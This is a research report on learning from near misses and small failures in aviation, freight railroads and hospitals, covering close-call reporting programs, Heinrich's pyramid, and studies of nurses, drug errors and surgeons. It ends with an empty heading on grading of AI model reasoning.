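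The FAA also checked helicopter charts across the country and set itself a deadline of October 29, 2026, for the updates. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, intended to make sure it acts quickly on lessons from near misses.

In its final report, the NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern near misses. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved when one happens. It also recommended that the Army start monitoring data from its helicopter flights and find out why its pilots file so few reports.

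In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's replies to 11 of the 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One dispute concerns "ADS-B In", equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). In an NTSB simulation, such a system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the alarm they received. The NTSB had argued for requiring the equipment since 2008. The FAA refused as late as November 2024, but one of its officials supported a requirement at the hearing on the collision. In July 2026 the NTSB pressed Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

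Skores (2026) reported in August, in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*, that aircraft were still getting too close together despite the changes. In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic it can handle (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

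These warnings don't show whether close encounters have become rarer. Removing Route 4 eliminated the crossing where the collision happened, but most of the 15,214 encounters may have occurred elsewhere. A fair comparison would repeat the radar count for the period since the changes, using the same distance limits and adjusting for the number of helicopter flights.

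## Freight railroads, close-call reporting and whether minor and major accidents share causes

More than 1,000 trains a year derailed in the United States over the past decade, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), a trade publication for insurers. Unlike airlines, large railroads therefore have enough accidents to study. Their managers can learn from their own accidents, other railroads' accidents or both, and the records go back far enough for researchers to see which helped.

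### The accident rate a railroad expects of itself

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied the largest US freight railroads, which regulators call Class 1, from 1975 to 2001. They argued that a railroad's aspiration level, the accident rate it expects of itself, affects what it learns from. Managers seldom write this rate down, so researchers usually estimate it from a company's past results and those of similar companies.

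Baum and Dahlin measured improvement by the cost of accidents, which gives more weight to a derailment that wrecks a mile of track than to a freight car that slips off the rails in a yard. A simple count would weight the two equally. But one very expensive accident can dominate a railroad's figures for the year. Cost is also an imperfect guide to danger, because an accident that does little damage can still kill a worker.

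They found that the further a railroad's accident rate was from its aspiration level, the less it benefited from its own operating and accident experience and the more it benefited from other railroads'. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers expect three accidents per million train miles. If the rate is 3.1, they will probably adjust their existing routines, perhaps by inspecting one type of track more often. If it is five, they have reason to doubt those routines and to find out what other railroads do.

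This makes sense for a railroad that is doing badly. It's less obvious why a railroad with far fewer accidents than expected would also look elsewhere. Perhaps its managers have time and money to spare for new ideas.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the result. It would make a railroad's own accidents look more useful after a bad year, but Baum and Dahlin found that railroads benefited less from their own accidents when their accident rates were far from the usual level. A bad year may also bring more attention from regulators, who know what has gone wrong at other companies. The railroad may then be learning from others because regulators are making it do so.

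### What outside investigators add

In a later study of the same industry and period, Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, distinguished four routes by which a railroad can learn from accidents:

- It analyses its own accidents.
- It copies what other railroads did after theirs.
- It adopts recommendations that outside investigators made after studying a particular accident.
- It follows regulations that resulted from an outside agency's study of accidents across the industry.

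Railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, and more from the investigators' recommendations than from the analyses behind them. Much of the benefit of other railroads' accidents came through recommendations and regulations, which suggests that railroads did not simply watch their competitors and draw their own conclusions. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

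A railroad that adopts a recommendation has still learned, in the sense that its routines have changed and it has fewer accidents. But its staff may be no better at diagnosing the next problem. Investigators also spend most of their time on accidents that caused serious damage. They rarely visit a yard where a train nearly derailed, and often nobody outside the crew knows about the incident.

### From a close call to a corrective action

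In 2002 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, noticed that accidents caused by human error had not fallen much in a decade. Its records showed what had happened but not why. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, explain why workers were reluctant to provide the missing information. Railroads punished people who broke safety rules. Under a 1908 law, injured workers could get compensation only by proving that the railroad had been negligent, so each side had a financial reason to blame the other.

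The FRA responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which it modelled on aviation's reporting system at NASA and began testing in 2007. Workers commonly report "run-through switches". A switch is a movable piece of track that directs trains onto one line or another. If it is set wrongly, a train can force its way through and damage it. That train often continues safely, but the next one may derail.

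GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, describes the process. For a conductor whose train has run through a switch, it works roughly like this:

1. The railroad, its unions and the FRA have already signed an agreement on which workers and events qualify for protection from discipline.
2. The conductor tells a manager about the damaged switch at once, and sends NASA a written report, usually within three working days. For an event that management doesn't know about, the report to NASA is enough.
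3. NASA staff check that the event qualifies and telephone the conductor if they need more detail. They combine the report with any others about the same event and remove identifying information.
4. A peer review team at the railroad, with members from the unions, management and the FRA, looks for the causes and recommends corrective actions.
5. Managers decide which actions to take and pay for them.
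6. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database, which held more than 17,500 by September 2022.

The system accepts only fairly mild events. It excludes anything that injured someone or released hazardous material, and any accident with damage above the FRA's reporting threshold, which was $11,300 in 2022. It also excludes sabotage, deliberate violations, drug and alcohol use, and events that a manager saw.

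*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a review team normally waits 30 to 90 days for a report, partly because NASA holds each one for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily match it to a particular shift. NASA can still warn a railroad about an urgent hazard within about five days. When NASA staff phone for more detail, they reach only 50% to 60% of reporters.

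### Four pilots and their comparison groups

Ranney and colleagues evaluated the first four pilots, at two freight and two passenger railroads, over about five years each. They don't say which results came from which railroad.

| Pilot | Derailments counted | Before or low use | After or high use | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | Another site at the same railroad: +9% |
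| Site 2 | Damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | None |
| Site 3 | All yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% | None |
| Site 4 | Human error, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% | Areas outside the pilot: −39% |

Sites 1 and 4 in the table had the same percentage fall in derailments from human error, but their comparison groups led to different conclusions. At Site 1, the rate at the comparison site did not change significantly, so the reporting system may well have helped. At Site 4, derailments fell almost as much in areas without the system, and the evaluators concluded that it had made no difference. Without those areas, they could have counted Site 4 as one of the two greatest successes. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, and the fall at Site 3 was not statistically significant.

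Even the result at Site 1 is not entirely secure. Its derailment rate began at more than twice the comparison site's, so it had more room to improve, and it was still higher at the end. The evaluators also chose what to measure at each site partly by asking staff where the system was working, and staff at Site 1 had already told them that derailments were falling. Choosing measures this way is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes a favourable result more likely even if the system did nothing.

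The evaluators also found that accident costs at Site 1 fell by 53% after the railroad started recording more run-through switches, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had left out one month because a single derailment had caused more than $2 million in damage. One expensive accident can also distort the results when costs are used to measure learning across the industry.

The clearest account of how reporting could prevent accidents comes from Site 2. Crews there had sometimes tried to repair damaged switches themselves to avoid punishment, and when they got it wrong, the next train derailed. Once they were protected from punishment, they told a manager, who had the switch repaired properly. Derailments from damaged switches were 30% lower in months when somebody reported a run-through switch to the system than in months without such reports and the years before the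 system began. The years with the system also had more snow, which causes derailments. After adjusting for snow, the evaluators put the reduction at close to 50%.

Most of this benefit seems to have come from telling a manager immediately, before NASA or the review team had done anything. The team also recommended ways to stop trains from running through switches, but its members weren't sure these worked, because it kept happening. The railroad had learned to find damaged switches sooner but may not have learned how to prevent the damage.

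There is somewhat better evidence that the review team's work reduced injuries at Site 2. Injuries fell by 18%, from 9.29 to 7.60 a month, while the railroad was carrying out corrective actions that could plausibly prevent them. Then many of the team's members left at once, the work slowed for more than a year, and injuries returned to their old level. This reversal makes the evidence more persuasive than the fall alone would be. However, members of the review team helped decide which actions counted as relevant to injuries, so the comparison was not independent of the people whose work it evaluated.

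Site 4 had the most reports per month and the worst results. Some of its workers seemed to care more about protection from discipline than about giving enough detail to prevent another event. A railroad could therefore double the number of reports it receives without learning more from them.

### What happened after the pilots

Later evidence is less encouraging. Multer and colleagues found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases but not consistently over time, and they could not separate the system's effect from that of other safety measures. PropertyCasualty360 reports that studies found about 20% fewer accidents among participants. That claim is much too general, because the four pilots measured different things and one pilot had no effect.

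An effect is hard to find partly because railroads seldom check whether their corrective actions work. Among the railroads that Multer and colleagues examined closely, only Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the northeast, formally tracked both its actions and the results. The evaluators also sorted 232 corrective actions from participating railroads. About 44% were administrative, such as new procedures or training, and only about 16% were engineering changes. Another 27% were things like signs and written notices. Signs are cheap and quick to put up, but they work only if conductors notice them, even when tired.

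Participation in close-call reporting has remained limited. After the pilot programs, both passenger railroads stayed and both freight railroads withdrew. By August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 US railroads were participating, covering about 23% of eligible workers, according to GAO. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, all the Class 1 freight railroads promised to join.

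The large railroads then disagreed with unions and the government over whether they could still discipline some of the workers who reported close calls (Funk, 2023, *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline*). Only BNSF and Norfolk Southern started pilots, and the federal working group that had been trying to bring in the large railroads disbanded in spring 2025 (Kelley, 2025, *A program for anonymous railway safety reports has been underutilized*). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* list, last updated in August 2026, has 21 entries, and Norfolk Southern's pilot is the only entry from a Class 1 freight railroad.

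The railroads' objection has some merit. Managers complained to evaluators that workers could use the system as a "get out of jail free card", and evidence from Site 4 suggests that some did. One possible compromise, which the FRA has tried with a Class 1 railroad, is to limit the number of protected reports about events that management already knows about.

Even willing participants can struggle to pass on what they learn. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot at three terminals of one large freight railroad, each with its own review team. Workers distrusted the pilot, partly because the railroad had dropped earlier safety programmes after a year and this one was also due to last a year. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal.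 When researchers asked, the team's members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not suggested a wider correction. United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles in 1974 had similarly not been passed on outside the company.

### Heinrich's pyramid

Reporting close calls can help prevent serious accidents only if close calls and serious accidents share causes. The usual argument that they do goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a pyramid, with the major injury at the top.

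People have drawn two different conclusions from the pyramid. One is that minor events greatly outnumber serious ones, which is true in most industries, although the ratio varies. The other is the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that minor and serious accidents have the same causes in similar proportions. In the thesis *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright argued that researchers had confused the two and had never tested the hypothesis properly.

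An invented rail yard shows why the difference matters. Its accidents match Heinrich's ratio exactly.

| Cause | No injury | Minor injury | Major injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips | 270 | 27 | 0 |
| Wrongly set switches | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 29 | 1 |

If the yard's managers halve the number of slips and trips, events without injury fall by 45%, from 300 to 165, and minor injuries fall by almost half. The managers will probably be pleased, but the risk of a major injury has not changed. If they instead halve the number of wrongly set switches, they also halve the risk of a major injury, but they may hardly notice the improvement because events without injury fall by only 5%.

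The yard still has useful warnings, because 30 of its harmless events have the same cause as the major injury. That overlap is enough for an investigator who wants to prevent major injuries. But a manager can judge safety by the total number of minor events only if the causes also occur in similar proportions among minor and major events.

Whether near misses and accidents share causes is a question to be tested with data, but many safety specialists treat the hypothesis that they do as settled. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018), a conference paper, states that near misses "will have the same underlying causes as accidents".

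### Testing the hypothesis on railways

The basic test of whether accidents and near misses share causes is to classify the causes of both in the same way and compare how often each cause appears. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005) made this comparison in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, using incidents involving train drivers at one UK railway company. Using a single company helps because if the accidents came from one railway and the near misses from another, any difference in causes might only reflect differences in equipment or training.

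Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, applied the test to Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, which the rail industry calls a "signal passed at danger" (SPAD). They found the same pattern of causes in the accidents as in the near misses, which supports the hypothesis.

This is useful to people investigating trains that pass red signals, but the hypothesis is also most likely to hold in this kind of case. A driver who misreads a signal and enters the next section of track has a near miss if the section is empty and may have a collision if another train is there. The driver's mistake is the same either way, and the outcome depends largely on where the other train is, so it would be surprising if the causes differed much.

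The result therefore supports learning from near misses of one kind to prevent accidents of the same kind. It gives little reason to think that a railway with fewer sprained ankles will have fewer collisions. A test could also find similar patterns because it included too few accidents to reveal a difference, or because investigators look for the same familiar causes in every event.

### Disasters that minor injuries do not predict

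The evidence against a broader version of the hypothesis comes mainly from plants that handle large quantities of flammable or toxic material. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its US refineries.

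Injury rates mostly count events like falls, cuts and strained backs. A refinery can reduce these by giving workers better gloves and making them hold the handrail, but neither will stop a tower from overflowing. BP's injury rate really was low, but it didn't measure the risk of that kind of accident.

Disasters in such plants can still have warning signs. The earlier valve failures at Shell were a warning of the Deer Park explosion. Counts of minor injuries would not have included those failures, but examining the valves might have revealed the fault.

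Train accidents have a similar division of causes. According to GAO, human error caused nearly 40% of them from 2002 to 2021, and the other 60% or so had other main causes, such as faulty track or equipment. The close-call system began with train crews and aimed mainly at human error. The success at Site 2 fits this, because workers reported damaged switches and the railroad then had fewer derailments caused by them.

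East Palestine fits it less well. The NTSB traced that derailment to an overheated wheel bearing. The pilot that Norfolk Southern joined afterwards covers engineers, conductors and dispatchers, judging by the unions that signed the agreements on the Federal Railroad Administration's list. These workers can report a missed speed restriction or a wrongly set switch, but they don't usually inspect bearings. Amtrak and New Jersey Transit have separate agreements for mechanical workers, who are more likely to notice worn equipment.

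Studying near misses helps an organization prevent only accidents that share their causes. A railroad that wants to prevent another derailment like the one in East Palestine could therefore work backwards from the accident to the milder events that would come before it. For an overheated bearing, the most useful warnings may be temperature readings from trackside detectors, including readings too low to set off an alarm, which conductors would not think to report as close calls.

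## Why hospitals often fix small failures without learning from them

Nurses notice most of what goes wrong on their wards because they have to deal with it before they can carry on looking after a patient. They are usually good at this, and Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, argued that this skill is part of the reason hospitals learn so little from small failures.

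### A night without clean linen

Tucker and Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures. They classed 28 as errors, such as forgetting to give a patient his medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that got in a nurse's way:

- missing or incorrect information,
- missing or broken equipment,
- missing or incorrect supplies,
- waiting for a person or a machine, and
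- several demands at the same time.

The nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied worked around 93% of the problems they encountered and did nothing more about them, which the researchers call first-order problem solving. In second-order problem solving, a person also acts on the cause. Only 7% of the nurses' responses qualified as second-order, even though telling the person responsible was enough to count.

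On one cancer ward, a night nurse ran out of clean linen. She walked to another unit that had some and took several sets, so that the other nurses on her ward would have some too. It took a few minutes and cost almost nothing. (Nurses at other hospitals sometimes had linen sent over by taxi.)

When a ward runs out of linen and a nurse takes some from another unit, the patients get clean beds, but nobody in charge of the linen learns of the shortage. If the laundry sent ten sets too few, its manager sees that the hospital used its linen, as it does every night, and hears no complaint from the ward. The second unit is now short, and if its nurses complain, the laundry may start sending extra linen to a unit that had enough to begin with. If the first nurse had left patients in dirty sheets, somebody would probably have asked why the ward ran out.

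A nurse on a children's cancer ward handled a different problem in the second-order way. A new nurse from intensive care had brought a sleeping two-year-old to the ward and left him on his specialized bed, which intensive care needed back. The cancer nurse returned the bed and phoned the intensive care manager. She began by saying "I don't want to get anyone in trouble", then explained what had happened so that the new nurse would know next time.

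Nurses rarely report small problems, partly because reporting takes time. At the rate Tucker and Edmondson observed, a nurse would meet five or six problems in an eight-hour shift. Coping with them took an average of 33 minutes per shift, or five or six minutes per problem. If each report took ten minutes, a nurse who reported every problem would lose another 50 to 60 minutes. A report that ended a nightly shortage would save at least ten minutes within two nights, but the nurse can't count on anyone acting on it. One nurse told the researchers that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

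Nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for an average of 45 minutes, so laziness doesn't explain why hospitals fail to learn from small failures. Tucker and Edmondson blame three arrangements that hospitals normally consider strengths: nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong, wards run with no spare staff, and managers leave nurses to run things themselves. Most of the nurses they interviewed felt satisfied after getting around an obstacle, and most believed their managers expected them to cope alone.

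People on these wards noticed small failures and fixed them, but what they knew rarely reached anyone who could remove the cause. In 91% of the problems, information or materials had failed to reach the nurse properly, so the cause often lay in another department. Sitkin had worried about a different problem, that people would overlook failures that were too small.

Some of the problems nurses worked around, such as running out of linen, were almost harmless, but others involved missing medication. One patient spent an extra night in intensive care because a drug had not arrived in time for a procedure. The researchers did not track whether any of the problems led to an injury, so nobody knows how many were precursors of something serious.

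The 93% may be a little high, because an observer who follows a nurse for one shift would miss it if the nurse raised the linen shortage at a meeting the next week. A third of the observation also took place at one small hospital. Bad nursing is unlikely to explain the figure, because the researchers chose most of the hospitals for their reputation for good nursing.

Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift on the ward and follow up on what nurses tell them. They also want hospitals to value the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department. They estimate that a 200-bed hospital wastes $256,000 worth of nurses' time a year on workarounds. They did not test how much of that a hospital would recover by fixing the causes.

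### Why better-led units recorded more errors

Nurses have little to fear from reporting that the laundry sent too few sheets, but it is harder for them to admit that they gave a patient the wrong drug. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) describes a patient recovering from heart surgery who had a bag of lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, hanging instead of heparin, which prevents clots. At least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the error.

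Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. To Edmondson's surprise, the rates were higher in units where staff thought better of their manager. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with the manager's coaching, and correlated about as strongly with the quality of relationships within the unit.

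Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Managers in the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), and one nurse there recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for what these units had, a team's shared belief that members can speak up about errors without being punished.

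The way the errors came to light supports this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions had no clear relationship with leadership either. This is what one would expect if fear was keeping people from reporting errors, since nobody has a reason to hide a reaction that was nobody's fault. All these correlations are rough because there were only eight units.

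Willingness to report probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If every unit made errors at the same rate, investigators must have missed more than nine out of ten errors in the unit with the lowest detected rate, even though they read the charts daily. Some units probably did make more errors than others, perhaps because they gave more drugs. Edmondson accepts that her data can't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

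A hospital director who ranked units by reported errors could therefore punish the best managers. Rewarding units for high counts wouldn't work either, because a unit can also have a high count by making many mistakes. Hospitals still have this problem thirty years later. As'ad (2026) writes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that when near-miss reports rise, leaders can't tell whether care is getting worse or staff are reporting more.

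### Near misses that staff would report

Staff report a near miss only if they think it is worth reporting. In radiation treatment, this may depend on whether the near miss reassures them (a "resilient" near miss) or worries them (a "vulnerable" one). In *Missing the near miss*, Kundu, Jung and Valle (2021) surveyed staff about hypothetical cases of a patient with a pacemaker receiving radiation treatment.

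In a companion study, the same group surveyed 78 staff in the radiation oncology department of an academic hospital, 61% of those they approached. Staff answered questions about psychological safety and rated their willingness to report each of five events, ranging from standard care to an event that harmed the patient. The odds ratios below show how willingness to report changed as psychological safety increased.

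| Event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, no harm | No clear effect | |
| Harm could have happened | No clear effect | |
| Somebody caught the problem by luck | 1.60 | 1.10–2.33 |
| Harm almost happened | 1.60 | 1.07–2.37 |
| The patient came to harm | 1.96 | 1.19–3.23 |

An odds ratio of 1.60 would raise the chance that someone is willing to report from 50% to about 62%. Staff were also more willing to report a near miss if they saw it as a failure rather than a success.

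The group concluded that psychological safety matters more the closer an event comes to harming someone. The estimates fit this, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the real effect could be the same for all three of the more serious events. The lack of a clear effect for the mildest near miss may be more important. If people don't think anything went wrong, making it safe to speak up won't get them to report it. A department may also have to tell staff which harmless events to report.

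The survey measured what people said they would do, and they seem to do a good deal less in practice. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, of whom 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous year. The most common kind was a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles, which can mean that one is still inside the patient. Only 31% of those 1,551 nurses had formally reported a near miss. They reported roughly one in five of the near misses they saw, an estimate based on the midpoints of the ranges they chose from in the survey.

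### What surgeons learn from a death

Reporting a failure is useful only if someone learns from it. A patient's death is not a small failure, but hospitals record deaths reliably enough for researchers to study whether surgeons improve afterwards. In the late 1990s, surgeons began to perform coronary bypass operations without stopping the heart, which takes more skill because they cut and stitch while it beats. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 of these operations over ten years in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*. About 3% of the patients died in hospital.

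The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how a surgeon's past results and those of colleagues at the same hospital changed the odds that the surgeon's next patient would die. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

| Past experience | One more such case: odds of the next patient dying | A typical difference (one standard deviation) in such cases |
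|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7% lower | 46% better results |
| Surgeon's own patient died | 19% higher | 76% worse results |
| Colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower | 37.5% better results |

For a patient with a 3% risk of dying, one earlier death under the same surgeon raises the risk to about 3.5%, and the surgeon would need about 24 successful operations to offset the increase. One earlier death under a colleague instead lowers the risk from 3% to about 2.9%. The evidence on colleagues is weaker. Their failures appeared to reduce the risk, and to reduce it more than their successes did, but neither result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

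KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, the idea in psychology that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who thinks a patient was too ill to save has no reason to operate differently next time, but may well look for the mistake when a colleague's patient dies. Surgeons' own failures had a less harmful effect when they had more past successes, or when more of their colleagues' patients had died. The researchers suggest that success makes a failure less threatening to admit. They had no data on what the surgeons believed, so they inferred these explanations from patient deaths.

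Another possibility is that some surgeons gradually took on sicker patients. That would produce more deaths both early and later, even if nobody's skill had changed. The researchers found no significant link between a surgeon's earlier deaths and the measured risk of later patients, but they concede that patients may have become riskier in ways the records didn't capture. The data also included fewer than 200 patient deaths across the 71 surgeons, an average of under three each.

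Bennett and Snyder's objection to running totals also applies here, but the bias they found makes past failures look helpful and past successes look harmful. KC and colleagues found the opposite, so this bias probably doesn't explain their result. Bennett and Snyder's analysis of liver transplants also found a higher risk just after a death.

If the pattern is real, a hospital can learn from a death even while the surgeon responsible gets worse. KC and colleagues suggest this might help explain why launch organizations improved after failures, since an organization can replace the people who failed. A less drastic response would be to tell colleagues about the case and have someone other than the surgeon examine it. Failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect on a surgeon's results, so any learning between surgeons apparently stayed within one hospital.

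### Reports that nobody follows up

Governments set up national reporting systems to share lessons between hospitals. England's began in 2003 and by the mid-2010s was receiving roughly 1.5 to 1.7 million reports a year. About a fifth were about patients falling, according to Carl Macrae, a critic of the system who had done fieldwork with airline investigators.

In 2016 Macrae argued that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach to safety. He recalled that in 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, most of which were only of historical interest. The airline's safety depended on the people who investigated new events and got something changed. He thought hospitals had built up similar records without enough people to do that work.

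He also objected to how hospitals used the reports. Many treated a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. But when staff keep reporting the same kind of event, the hospital isn't learning from the reports, however good staff are at making them. A falling number is also ambiguous, since people may have stopped noticing the problem or got tired of reporting it. And in many hospitals staff reported to their own managers, who could filter out bad news or use it against them, whereas airlines usually have reports handled by a safety team that answers to the board.

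Macrae wanted to keep reporting, arguing that a report needs only to start an inquiry. If a patient receives another patient's medicine, that fact alone justifies finding out why, and the investigation will supply the details. On this view, it matters little that reports miss most harm or that some kinds of staff report more than others. These flaws make reports unfit for measuring safety, but an investigator can still use the reports to find a dangerous piece of equipment.

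The defence works only if someone carries out the inquiry. With 1.7 million reports a year, spending one working day on each would take about 7,700 full-time staff. Hospitals therefore have to ignore most reports, group them, or, as Macrae preferred, ask for fewer. They could specify the events they most want to hear about, such as missing critical equipment or too few staff, and count routine falls another way.

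Researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from English and Welsh primary care argued for making greater use of the data. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, they agreed that collecting more reports was not a worthwhile aim in itself, but thought careful analysis could find lessons in the existing ones. Macrae answered that such analysis could help people choose what to investigate, but worried that it still distracted hospitals from investigating.

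Searching a database of incident reports and investigating incidents locally suit different problems. A search might show that the same confusing label has caused one mistake at each of fifty clinics, a pattern that a single investigator is unlikely to notice. The database won't explain why a ward runs out of linen, but somebody could find out by walking to the laundry. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) argues for concentrating on this local work because both national and local systems receive more reports than they can handle.

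### England's new framework

England has since tried to shift effort from counting incidents to learning from them. Its earlier policy, dating from 2010, required hospitals to investigate "serious incidents". *Closing investigations* notes that the criteria for these ran to almost two pages and focused on harmful outcomes. That focus made it easy to neglect a near miss with the same cause as a death.

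The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced that policy. The National Health Service (NHS) introduced it in August 2022 and required all NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, to use it from autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026). Trusts no longer have to investigate every event that causes harm. They can choose which events to investigate, including near misses, based on what they might learn, and they are supposed to examine the whole system of work rather than look for somebody to blame.

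England's national safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), gathered feedback from hundreds of people who attend its courses. HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* reports that they welcomed the framework but that trusts had supported it very unevenly. Some trusts hired dedicated investigators. At others, staff trained in their own time, and investigators short of time relied on written statements when they should have interviewed people. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched were in much the same position, because they were also supposed to solve problems at the source without any hours set aside for it.

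*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares investigators' recommendations before and after the change at one large mental health trust, using seven randomly chosen reports from 2022 and all seven from 2024. The 2024 reports scored higher for quality, 1.73 out of 2 against 1.09, and did much better at involving patients and families. The researchers then sorted the recommendations by how reliably each type prevents harm.

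| Type of recommendation | Old approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the hazard (strongest) | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Design a barrier or safer process | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Training, reminders and policies (weakest) | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Total | 57 | 136 |

Although the new reports contained slightly more of the two stronger types of recommendation than the old ones (15 against 10), the share of weak recommendations went up because their number more than doubled. A ward manager who used to get eight recommendations from an investigation now gets about nineteen, most of them for staff to remember something or follow a policy. The most common recommendation under both approaches was to remind staff of an existing standard.

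The differences could easily be due to the incidents themselves, because the comparison covers seven reports on each side, from one trust in the early days of the framework. All seven new investigations concerned a suicide or other non-accidental death, or a homicide. The trust could have fully investigated a near miss but did not do so that year, although it may have examined some in shorter reviews.

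Better evidence should come from the Response Study, a national evaluation that was due to run until May 2026 but has yet to post results. Macrae leads it with Jane O'Hara, a patient safety researcher, according to THIS Institute's *Evaluating the patient safety incident response framework*. One of its topics is fairness, since a trust that can choose what to investigate may leave some patients' injuries uninvestigated.

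### Whether reporting near misses protects patients

Nobody seems to have shown that reporting near misses leads to fewer injured patients. *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed research on incident reporting in general and found that it had improved some processes of care, but found little evidence that it identified hazards better than other methods. Medical practices in North America that set up anonymous near-miss reporting collected 632 reports and started 32 improvement projects. This work may have prevented injuries, but the number of projects doesn't show whether it did.

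*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* cites an estimate that preventable harm affects nearly one in 20 patients, and notes limited progress in two decades of national safety policy. This record is discouraging, but reporting might still have helped. Hospitals have become busier and treat older and sicker patients, so harm could have risen further without reporting.

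The most concrete claim of fewer accidents comes from IHPN, a trade body for private hospitals. Its *PSIRF in the independent sector* describes a project in which staff reviewed every patient fall under the new framework and looked for causes such as clutter, unclear communication and patients needing the toilet. Falls dropped from 36 in one year to 14 in the next. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance if the underlying risk stayed the same, but a hospital is more likely to start a project on falls after a bad year, and a trade body is more likely to publicize one that worked. The project found no significant reduction in how badly patients were hurt, though 14 falls are too few to say much about severity.

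These were also actual falls, so the project provides little evidence about near misses. To find out whether near-miss reporting prevents injuries, researchers would have to count injuries without relying on what staff choose to report. Edmondson's investigators partly did this in the 1990s by reading every patient's chart daily. That method is expensive, and the charts contained only what somebody had written down.

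## Repeated accidental grading of model reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

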